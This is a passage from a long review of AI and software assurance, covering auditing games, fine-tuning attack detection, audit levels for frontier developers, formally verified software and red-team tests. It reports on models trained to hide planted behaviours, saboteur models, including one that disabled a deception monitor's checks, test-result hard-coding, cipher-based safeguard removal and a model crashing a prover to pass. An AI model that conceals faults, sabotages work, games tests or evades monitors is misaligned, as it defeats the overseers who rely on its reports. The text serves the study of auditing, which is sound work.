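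Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger set of targets. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and gave each copy one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations on AI safety. To plant each behaviour, they trained some copies on 3,000 conversations that display it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The copies often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using two methods, one more effective than the other. The combinations of behaviours and training methods gave them 56 models.

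The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then made ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many openings of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
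| Chat, plus many requests to write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose first words are already written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus the results of an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus "honesty steering" | 22.3% |

With the three best tools, a second AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts and the agent received all the answers at once. The same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write the prompts itself. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it.

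Some tools made the agent worse at finding faults. Honesty steering adds a fixed pattern to the network's internal activity to make its answers more honest. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead. Agents also sometimes had good evidence but didn't understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. An interpretability tool pointed to competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never found the cheating.

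How the researchers trained the model mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker concealment training. On models that learned from conversations and received the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor doesn't know which of these a new model resembles, so she can't apply the benchmark's detection rates to her own audit.

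### Accusing a sound model

Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, and an agent can be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. That is reasonable for comparing tools, but an auditor of a real model has to decide whether there is anything to find. An auditor that always says yes will never miss a fault, and some auditors say yes almost every time. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), an automated auditor asked whether a model had a hidden policy said yes in all ten runs when there was one and in nine out of ten when there wasn't.

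In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and included two versions without this training. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations across the models. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits before release, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly. In one transcript, a model was asked to repair a crashing program that monitors AI systems for deception, and it did so by making the program's checks return nothing.

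Coin tosses would classify all five models correctly once in 32 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Still, five models are too few to give useful estimates of the error rates. By the formula for clean test runs, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, zero false alarms on two sound models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%, and zero misses on three saboteurs with a miss rate as high as 63%.

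The agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged sabotage in individual conversations. But when it summarised thousands of conversations, many with some erratic behaviour, it left the clear cases out of its report, and they hardly changed the averages. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself.

### Planted faults and natural ones

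The saboteurs were easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing, and because they also sabotaged some coding work that had nothing to do with Anthropic. But the two sound models in the game misbehaved more often than the Claude models that Anthropic sells, which made the saboteurs stand out less. Treutlein and colleagues write that the agent would have caught all three without help if it had compared them with the ordinary version of the same model.

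Auditors' detection rates for planted faults could overstate or understate how often they would find natural ones. Researchers usually plant a fault with a short burst of extra training on one narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that this changes a small and readable part of the network. A fault that built up gradually over the whole of training might leave no such trace, which would make it harder to find. But researchers also often train their models to withstand the questions an auditor would ask, and many natural faults are not hidden in this way. For example, a model that flatters everybody does so openly. Determining whether the rates are too high or too low would require a collection of natural faults that auditors didn't know about beforehand.

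Years of work have not produced a dependable detector even for planted faults. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) sums up a government research programme on backdoors, which it calls trojans. The programme began with detecting trojans and later put more emphasis on making them harmless. The report concludes that both remain difficult enough to need further research.

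A model that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests, which weakens any evidence that auditors draw from its behaviour.

### What each kind of access adds

Auditors can have different amounts of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send it queries and read the answers. With white-box access, they can also examine its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the activity inside the network. They may also see the training data, or the developer's records of how the model was trained, tested and released. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, note that outside researchers and users generally have only black-box access, while the developer's own staff can see everything. Independent auditors, whose findings outsiders have more reason to believe, therefore tend to have less access than the developer's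 staff.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured how much an auditor's access matters and counted false alarms. They studied fine-tuning, in which a company trains its model further on data sent by a customer. A dishonest customer can use this to remove the model's safeguards, even with data in which no single example looks harmful. In one such attack, the model learns a cipher and gives harmful answers only to requests written in it. The model behaves well when an auditor sends ordinary questions, but an auditor who reads the training data can learn the cipher and use it to test the model.

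Egler and colleagues tested their auditing agent on 13 models, eight made by attacks and five harmless fine-tuned ones. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers then set the alarm threshold so that harmless models would trigger it 1% of the time.

| What the auditing agent could do | Attacks detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
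| Query the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| Run a standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| Query, read the data and run the standard set | 35.6% |
| Query, read the data and adapt the standard set to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| Use every tool | 56.2% |

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious. At these rates, an agent with every tool would flag 56 of them, along with 99 harmless jobs, so about a third of its alarms would be correct. It would pass the other 44 malicious jobs, so a job that passed would have about a 0.45% chance of being malicious, compared with 1% before the audit. If the agent could only send queries, that chance would remain at almost exactly 1% after a pass.

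The figures in the table are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Each of the five harmless models was audited 20 times, so a false-alarm rate of 1% is a single audit. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, detection by the agent with every tool fell from 56.2% to 6.2%, while the agent with fewer tools, which adapted its requests to the suspected attack, still detected 45.3%. The extra tools had also raised the scores of some harmless models.

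Access to the inside of the network gives more mixed results. It was important for finding the hidden objective in the original game. Sheshadri and colleagues also recount a separate game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which queries alone weren't enough to identify models that deliberately underperform in tests. But in AuditBench, the best tools needed only queries. White-box tools helped somewhat with the easiest models and, on average, made the agent slightly worse on those with the stronger concealment training. For now, the weights are useful mainly to auditors who also have good tools for reading them. Training data is easier to use because it may show an auditor directly what the model has learned.

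### A proposal for auditing whole companies

A developer's records can show things that no study of a model can, such as whether the model under audit is the one customers use, or whether the company has another model it hasn't mentioned. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes giving independent auditors access to such records at companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security and examine the company as a whole.

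Their reason is that an audit can be right about what it examined and still misjudge the risk. The audited model may be the best behaved of many that the company runs. The company may later change a setting, such as a filter or the tools the model can use. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company may also protect its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly, and a thief who stole them could run the model without the safeguards the auditors tested.

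The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditors must take on trust:

| Level | Length and access | What the auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
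| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to internals; samples of training data and logs; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model, the training data and the company's decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
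| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown weaknesses in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors can draw different conclusions at each level. Brundage and colleagues suggest that at AAL-1 auditors might say, for example, that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The value of that finding depends on how good the testing was. At AAL-2 the auditors could say that they had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. At AAL-3 they could say that the company's use of computing power leaves no room for an undisclosed training run above an agreed size. This last claim covers everything the company did, and is more like a designer's argument than a tester's.

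To reach the higher levels, auditors need the developer's help from the start. They can't add tamper-evident logs to a finished training run, just as Wheeler's auditor couldn't make a compiler's output repeatable afterwards. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often see documentation as optional and time-consuming, and that missing records and logs are among the main obstacles to auditing. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026, given some investment. They called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

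The proposal's lists of what each level can detect are expert judgements. An auditing game could test some of them, for instance by having a company hide a training run from auditors working at AAL-2.

The records also let auditors examine how a company works. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) consider this the main difference between assurance and auditing. They use "audit" more narrowly, to mean a check of a system's results, mostly after release, while assurance also covers the process that produced them, at every stage. They tried a set of interviews and checklists on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. They did not try to show that a better process leads to a better system, which they say would take long studies across many fields.

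### Faults that nobody planted

The games measure whether auditors can find faults that a researcher already knows about, but auditors in these experiments also found several that nobody knew about. Some of the harmless models that Egler and colleagues' agent flagged had unintentionally lost part of their safety training. One of the sound models in the sabotage game gave a false and misleading report while monitoring another AI system. Strict scoring counts these discoveries as false alarms, so the false-alarm rates may make auditors look worse than they are.

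These discoveries are the best argument for auditing. A designer can rule out only the failures she thought to cover in her specification, but an auditor can notice that a model is lying without a complete specification. Anthropic's red-teaming agent had no list of faults to look for, yet it found a pattern in Claude that the company named the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Probably no one would have thought to write a requirement against that beforehand.

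Vadlamani and colleagues argue instead that an audit does require a specification precise enough to measure. They cite the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. ProPublica objected that the program wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than it did other defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same thing for each group. Both were describing the same data, but they disagreed about which standard of fairness the program should meet. An auditor can thus discover that something looks wrong without a specification, but people need one to agree on whether it is a fault and to say what a clean audit has ruled out.

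Audits also work on existing systems, including those whose developers never planned to justify them. In mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and Anthropic says it learned about limitations in its own models. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then dealt with. There is currently no proof of good behaviour for large language models that could replace such tests.

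Nobody can tell from any of this how many faults are left. In a large red-teaming competition in 2025, people attacked AI systems already in commercial use and succeeded many times. Each success proves that a system can fail, but the total is much harder to interpret, because a thousand successful attacks may exploit one weakness or several hundred, and a different group of people might have found others. The Air Force's tiger teams also left their clients not knowing how many faults remained.

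### Behaviour that appears only in use

Even good auditors may be looking too early. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment. A deployed system receives new kinds of input, people find unplanned uses for it, and users adapt to it in ways that can amplify its biases. They give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Developers also connect models to other software and other models, so auditors learn little about the whole system by testing one model.

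One proposal is to treat auditing as continuous statistical monitoring. The auditor sets a limit, such as the largest acceptable difference in error rates between two groups, and uses live data to keep estimating the probability that the system has exceeded it. This is difficult because the correct answers often arrive late or not at all, and because patterns of use change, while the usual formulas assume they are stable. Safety also mostly lacks the measurable definitions that exist for fairness, some of which appear in regulations. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audits to list the assumptions behind their conclusions, and want those conclusions to lapse automatically when an assumption stops being true.

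A designer's argument has the same weakness wherever it depends on how people use the system. Even with the guard in the mail assistant, somebody has to notice when an employee adds a fraudster to the approved list.

Monitoring can't give confidence in a system before its first use, and it finds a harmful failure only after it happens. Verma and colleagues warn that when outside auditors arrive only after release, repairs may take a long time and the harm may spread in the meantime. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that developers must then quickly correct a system that people are already using, usually without time to retrain the model.

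## Software built together with a proof, and how the proofs held up

A formal proof can cover every request that the mail assistant's guard might receive, if the programmer writes the guard with the proof in mind. The Orange Book never required such proofs of running code. Researchers have since completed several, and others have attacked the results, so we now have some evidence of how well the proofs hold up.

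### A payment routine that cannot exceed its limit

Suppose the company's owner wants the guard to pay out at most $10,000 a day. The guard keeps a running total of the day's payments, called *spent*, in cents, and compares each request with the limit of 1,000,000 cents:

if amount ≤ limit − spent, send the money and add amount to spent; otherwise hold the request for the owner

The programmer specifies this routine with three statements. The precondition, which must be true before the routine runs, is that the amount is a whole number of cents and not negative. The postcondition, which must be true afterwards, is that the routine has either sent the amount and increased *spent* by exactly that much, or sent nothing and left *spent* unchanged. The invariant, which must be true before and after every run, is that *spent* is at least 0 and at most the limit.

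The proof has two cases. If the routine pays, the test has passed, so amount ≤ limit − spent, which means the new total, spent + amount, is within the limit. If it holds the request, the total doesn't change. Since *spent* is 0 at the start of the day, the invariant is true after the first request, therefore after the second, and so on for any number of requests of any size.

Many programmers would write the test as spent + amount ≤ limit, which means the same thing in ordinary arithmetic. But a computer that stores whole numbers in 32 bits can't go above 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum usually wraps round to a negative number. If the guard has already paid 500,000 cents and receives a forged invoice for 2,147,483,000 cents, the sum comes out at about −2.1 billion, which is below the limit, so the guard sends $21 million. A proof tool that models the machine's arithmetic rejects this version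 because the programmer can't show that the sum stays in range. Subtracting instead, as limit − spent, is safe because the invariant keeps the result between 0 and the limit.

The proof also assumes, as a precondition, that the amount isn't negative. A request for −500,000 cents would pass the test and reduce *spent*, allowing another $5,000 of payments. The calling code has to rule out negative amounts, and if nobody verifies that code, it belongs to the trusted base.

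### From specification to code

For larger programs, engineers write several descriptions of the same system, from abstract to detailed, and prove that each one refines the one above it, meaning that it can do only what the more abstract one allows.

An abstract specification of the guard might keep a list of the day's payments and allow it to add any requested payment, provided the list's sum stays within the limit. It leaves open which requests to pay first. A more detailed design might take them in order of arrival, and the code does the same but replaces the list with a single number, *spent*. The programmer relates the code to the specification by stating that *spent* equals the list's sum. She then proves that whenever the two are equal and the code takes a step, the specification allows a step after which they are equal again. For example, if the code adds 300 to *spent*, the specification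 allows a payment of 300 to be added to the list. Once she has proved this for every possible step, the limit she established for the list's sum also holds for *spent*.

Such proofs have too many cases for people to check reliably, so a program checks them. With a proof assistant such as Isabelle or Coq, a person works out the argument and the assistant checks every step. In a language such as Dafny, the programmer writes the preconditions, postconditions and invariants into the code, and an automatic solver looks for the proof. This saves labour, but it requires trusting the solver, which is a large program.

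### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine everything else on the computer. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first machine-checked proof that the code of a complete, general-purpose kernel matches its specification. seL4 is small, like the security kernel that the Air Force's panel wanted. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, a language close to the machine's own instructions.

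The team described the kernel at three levels. For example, when the kernel chooses which program to run next, the abstract specification allows any program that is ready. The executable specification, which the team generated from a prototype, searches queues of programs in order of priority. The C code does this with pointers and arrays. The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract one.

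In the model, user programs may do anything to the memory they can reach, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in a loop, and no program can subvert it with a malformed request. In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later added proofs about access control and about the binary code that the computer runs, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

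Most of the work went into invariants. The team proved more than 150, including one that every reference the kernel might use leads to an object of the expected type, and had to show that every operation preserves them. The effort a change takes therefore depends on how many invariants it disturbs. When the team added a call that combines several existing ones, the code took a day and the proof less than a week. Another change touched under 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it made the kernel create and delete access rights in places where the old proofs had assumed it would not.

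The project also bears on the dispute between Boyer and Moore, who distrusted proofs that cover only the design, and Neumann, who thought that work on the design brought the earliest benefits. Proving the design took eight person-years and exposed flaws in the algorithms, such as missing checks on user input. Proving that the C code matched the design took less than three more person-years and exposed 144 defects. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had previously found only 16, although nobody describes that earlier work as a determined search for bugs.

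None of the 144 errors was deep. They were mainly typing errors, misreadings of the specification, and changes that someone had forgotten to make everywhere. In one place the code checked for 0, but the hardware used 255 to signal that there was no interrupt. Klein and colleagues write that such simple errors could often have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Boyer and Moore were therefore right that a verified design can have faulty code beneath it. They insisted on verifying the code as well, which in this project took less effort than verifying the design.

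### CompCert and the random programs

Xavier Leroy, of the French research institute INRIA, built a C compiler called CompCert together with a proof in Coq that the code it produces behaves as the source program does. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards point out in *The HACMS program* (2017) that correct behaviour is much easier to state for a compiler than for a kernel. CompCert also translates programs in more than ten separate passes, so Leroy could divide the proof by pass. The compiled code runs about 12% slower than code from GCC, a widely used compiler, at GCC's second level of optimisation.

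In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten ordinary compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program prints a number that summarises the result of its computation. The testers compile the program with several compilers and compare the numbers, and if one number differs from the majority, the compiler that produced it is probably wrong. This works only if each program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith must avoid 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined. Majority voting would also fail if compilers shared their mistakes, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

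In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others wrongly, but CompCert's bugs were outside what the proof covered. Six were in the unverified front end, which reads the source code. Two more came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The developers had assumed that the next tool in the chain would reject oversized numbers, and it did.

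Csmith found bugs in the middle part of all the other compilers, which optimises the program, but none in CompCert's middle part, which was verified. After the developers extended the proof to some of the front end, testing for about six years of processor time found no wrong translations in the version they were working on.

Yang and colleagues designed Csmith mainly to find bugs in the middle part of a compiler, which optimises code, so it was a demanding test of CompCert's optimisations. But its programs left out some features of C, including strings, recursion and floating-point numbers. Testing with Csmith also improved LLVM, an ordinary compiler. The share of random programs that LLVM translated wrongly fell from 0.03% in version 2.7 to 0.0002% in version 2.8, as its developers fixed the bugs that Csmith had found. Csmith generated the programs for this measurement too, so LLVM may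 have improved less on other code.

### Searching verified distributed systems for bugs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which have to agree even though messages between them may arrive late or out of order. Programmers find the protocols for this notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it with tools that repeated or reordered messages and simulated disk errors. They found 16 bugs:

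| Where the bugs were | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had saved the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specifications | 2 | A check tested the wrong variable and so could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, a build tool reported that any program at all was correct |
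| The protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. Still, it is impressive that they found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, since they looked specifically for them.

One bug in the table's first row was in code that Verdi's developers had generated from verified code. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another would crash while preparing to send it the missing entries, because a function ran out of memory. The developers had proved what the function computes but not how much memory it needs.

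The payment routine could fail much as the server that lost its backup did. If the power goes off after the guard has sent the money but before it has saved the new total, the guard restarts with the old total and can exceed the limit. The proof assumes that sending the money and saving the total happen as one event, and the surrounding code has to ensure that they do.

The code that connects verified parts to everything else is typically only a few hundred lines long, so people can test it intensively. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for this code, the specifications and the tools, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

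### A drone and a helicopter under attack

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested software of this kind on real vehicles in its HACMS programme. Fisher and colleagues report that a red team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles, with full access to documents and source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. The team could take over a small drone in flight and shut out the legitimate operator.

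Engineers then rebuilt the drone's software, partly in a new language that rules out common memory errors. They proved, among other things, that the drone ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. The red team had another six weeks with the source code and could not break in by radio.

In the next phase, the engineers used seL4 to divide the drone's mission computer into two compartments. One held the critical code, and the other held Linux and an unverified camera program. This time the red team started with full control of the Linux compartment. The team could destroy the camera program, even during a flight, but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight controls. Tests on the Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without pilots, had the same result, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. As with the mail-reading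 component in the restructured assistant, the security of the rest of the system did not depend on the camera program behaving correctly.

This result is more informative than a red team's failure usually is, because the first assessment showed that six weeks were enough to find serious vulnerabilities in ordinary vehicles. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original drone had essentially no security, so requiring credentials would have stopped some attacks even without any proofs.

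Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final report, is more reserved than the account by Fisher and colleagues. It credits the engineers with an unprecedented level of security against many important kinds of attack, but says that vulnerabilities remained at the end. An aircraft could leave its permitted zone, and attackers could make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because its software poorly modelled how quickly the vehicle slows down. Draper attributes both failures to specifications that did not match what people wanted. Other weaknesses were in communications, many aspects of which the programme had excluded from the start. Some users also misunderstood what the proof tools guaranteed and believed their systems were safer than they were.

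Fisher and colleagues say the helicopter's software for staying within its zone had been proved correct. That is compatible with Draper's findings if the specification itself allowed an aircraft to leave its zone.

### Where the failures gathered

In all these tests, nobody reported a case where the assumptions of a proof held but the software broke the proved property. This wasn't guaranteed, because a fault in a proof checker, or in the mathematical model of a programming language, could have let a false proof through. The reported failures came from false assumptions, incomplete specifications, and tools that people misused or that wrongly reported success. Fonseca and colleagues explain the good record of verified code as a kind of redundancy. Such code can break a verified property only if it contains a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, happens to hide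 the first.

These studies make a small start on supplying the figures about proved properties that Littlewood and Strigini found missing in 2011. Testers found no failure of a proved property, within its assumptions, in five systems: seL4, CompCert and the three distributed systems. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an unbroken record gives a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, that the next system will do as well, slightly less than the 90% prior in the earlier calculation. Even that estimate is generous, because the testers may have missed failures and because leading specialists built all five systems.

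But users depend on the whole system, and whole systems have a worse record. Verdi's servers crashed and lost data, early versions of CompCert translated some programs wrongly, and the HACMS vehicles still had vulnerabilities. A proof is therefore strong evidence about the part it covers. Testers should spend most of their time on the rest, where confidence has to come from other evidence.

### What a proof costs

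Fisher and colleagues collected figures on the size and effort of verified systems, including these:

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13 |
| certiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 |
| RockSalt, which checks programs before a browser runs them | 100 | 10,000 | under 2 |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 with the proof | – | 3 |
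| FSCQ file system | 24,000 with the proof | – | under 5 |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 with the proof | – | 0.5 |

Where code and proof are counted separately, there are between 9 and 100 lines of proof for every line of code. The figure for seL4 includes later additions. The 2009 seL4 proof had 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4.

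seL4 took 13 person-years, 11 of them for the proof, and the team spent another 9 on reusable tools and methods. The proof covered about 7,500 lines of C, so those 11 person-years come to about three lines per person per day, assuming 220 working days a year. Specialists had verified two to six lines per day on the Encrypted Packet Interface decades earlier. Better tools let the team prove more about a more complicated program, but not work faster. Klein and colleagues expected that another similar kernel would take 6 person-years to verify.

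Few people can do this work. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. They advise developers to verify only the code on which a system's security depends, and to write it together with its proof instead of verifying existing code. With existing code, the verifier has to work out from the code and its documentation what is supposed to be true, and can't choose a structure that makes the proof easier. Draper's team had some experience with existing code, having built tools that extract a mathematical model from it. The team's results included a proof that a small program blinks two lights correctly, and the rediscovery of an attack that people had already found by hand.

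Developers who can accept a weaker guarantee can use methods that take less work. Facebook's Infer tool checks each change to the company's mobile apps in under ten minutes, but it looks only for code that uses a reference pointing to nothing or fails to release resources such as memory.

### AI models that write code and proofs

AI could reduce the labour of writing programs and proofs, since the author of a proof needn't be trusted, as with proof-carrying code. If a language model writes a wrong program or a bad proof, the checker rejects it, and the attempt wastes only computing time.

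Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, measured how often this succeeds. "Vericoding" is their name for giving a language model a formal specification and having it write code that provably meets it. They collected 12,504 specifications and tried models that were already on the market:

| Language | Specifications | Success rate, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
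| Verus, for programs in Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The rates are a fair comparison of the languages only if the problems were equally hard. Part of the gap may come from Dafny's solver, which finds many proof steps automatically. On verification alone in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year, so newer models may well do better on the whole task.

A benchmark score also doesn't show how a model would do on a kernel like seL4, which has 150 interrelated invariants. Someone had already written the benchmark's specifications, too. If models make proofs easy to produce, writing specifications will be a larger share of the remaining work.

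The trusted base also needs more protection when an untrusted machine writes the program. Fonseca and colleagues remark that faults in verification tools matter more if the programmer is an adversary. One build tool they studied approved every program when the prover crashed. An honest programmer would trigger this fault only by accident, but a language model that does whatever raises its score, like the one in Marks and colleagues' auditing game, might learn to crash the prover on purpose. One defence is to recheck the finished proof with a small, independent checker. Klein and colleagues note that Isabelle can export its proofs for this purpose.

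### Whether the specification is the right one

A second checker gives no protection against a gap in the specification, and the specification of the payment routine has at least two. A routine that held every request would meet it, because the postcondition always allows the routine to send nothing. A routine that paid the same invoice twice would also meet it, as long as the day's total stayed within the limit. The programmer could close the first gap by requiring the routine to pay whenever the amount fits within the limit. She would have to close the second by giving every invoice a number and specifying that the guard pays each numbered invoice only once.

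IronFleet had a gap much like the second one. When a network delivers a request twice, users generally expect the servers to carry it out once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this property, and they added a comment to the code saying so. A user who knew only that IronFleet was verified could still easily have assumed that the proof covered duplicate requests.

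Klein and colleagues accept that a proof can't guarantee that the specification describes what users expect, but argue that a specification is easier to examine than a program. When both are written in the same notation, seL4's abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code, and it uses simpler concepts. But it still has 4,900 lines, and a reader can spot a wrong line more easily than a missing one.

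Fonseca and colleagues therefore suggest testing specifications. They wrote a tool that damages a program at random and runs the verifier again. If a damaged version still passes, the specification may be missing a requirement. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and about 8,000 attempts to find a version that passed with protection against repeated requests switched off. A person still has to decide whether each such change matters.

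Another method is to prove things about the specification itself. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter, and proved that a single request could change the counter to any value. The specification was therefore incomplete, since it allowed behavior nobody would want. They recommend that people who didn't write the specification devise such tests, because those who wrote it are likely to overlook the same things again.

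These methods can reveal a missing requirement, but they can't show whether a specification describes the physical world correctly. The HACMS ground vehicle hit obstacles because the model of its braking was poor. Improving such a model requires driving the vehicle and measuring how quickly it stops.

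## Proofs about systems that contain trained neural networks

The programmer of the payment routine could state exactly what it should do and give a reason for every line she wrote. Someone who wants to prove that a car's neural network recognises pedestrians has neither advantage. The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, and nobody can write down a rule for which grids show a pedestrian. If anyone could, an ordinary program could apply the rule, and the car wouldn't need a network. The requirement that a chat model "be helpful" is even vaguer.

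The structure of the network doesn't make a proof easier either. The seL4 team could prove its invariants one operation at a time because people had designed each operation for a specific purpose. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together until its errors become rare, so no group of weights has a stated purpose that could serve as a step in a proof. Interpretability researchers try to work out such purposes after training, but Casper and Mindermann consider it unclear how much the field's new techniques improve on simpler ones.

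People can still prove narrower properties. The most common is local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular image alters the network's answer. This specification relies on a person's label for that one image and doesn't define what a pedestrian is. Engineers can specify more when the inputs have a physical meaning. For example, Collins Aerospace has published networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last, with the requirement that the estimate stay within a given range whenever the sensor readings stay within given ranges.

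### Bounding what a network can output

A typical neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. Imagine a network with two such neurons that decides whether a picture shows a stop sign. To keep the example small, its only input is x, the amount by which someone has darkened or brightened the picture, from −1 to 1:

first neuron: a = max(0, x + 1)

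second neuron: b = max(0, x)

output: y = a − b + 0.5

A positive output means "stop sign". Testing can't cover every value of x, because there are infinitely many. Interval arithmetic covers them all at once by working out the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it. Since x + 1 is between 0 and 2, so is a, and b is between 0 and 1. The lower bound on the output combines the smallest a with the largest b, which gives 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The upper bound is 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. This range includes negative numbers, so the method fails to prove that the output is always positive.

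The property still holds. The smallest a occurs at x = −1 and the largest b at x = 1, so they never occur together. Interval arithmetic discards that information, so its bounds, though always correct, are often too wide.

One remedy is to split the range. For x between −1 and 0, b is always 0 and a is between 0 and 1, so y is at least 0.5. For x between 0 and 1, a is at least 1 and b is at most 1, so y is also at least 0.5, which completes the proof. Another remedy is to bound each neuron by a straight line in x instead of a fixed number. Over the whole range, a equals x + 1, and b is never more than (x + 1)/2. So y is at least (x + 1)/2 + 0.5, which is never below 0.5, and this proves the bound without splitting the range.

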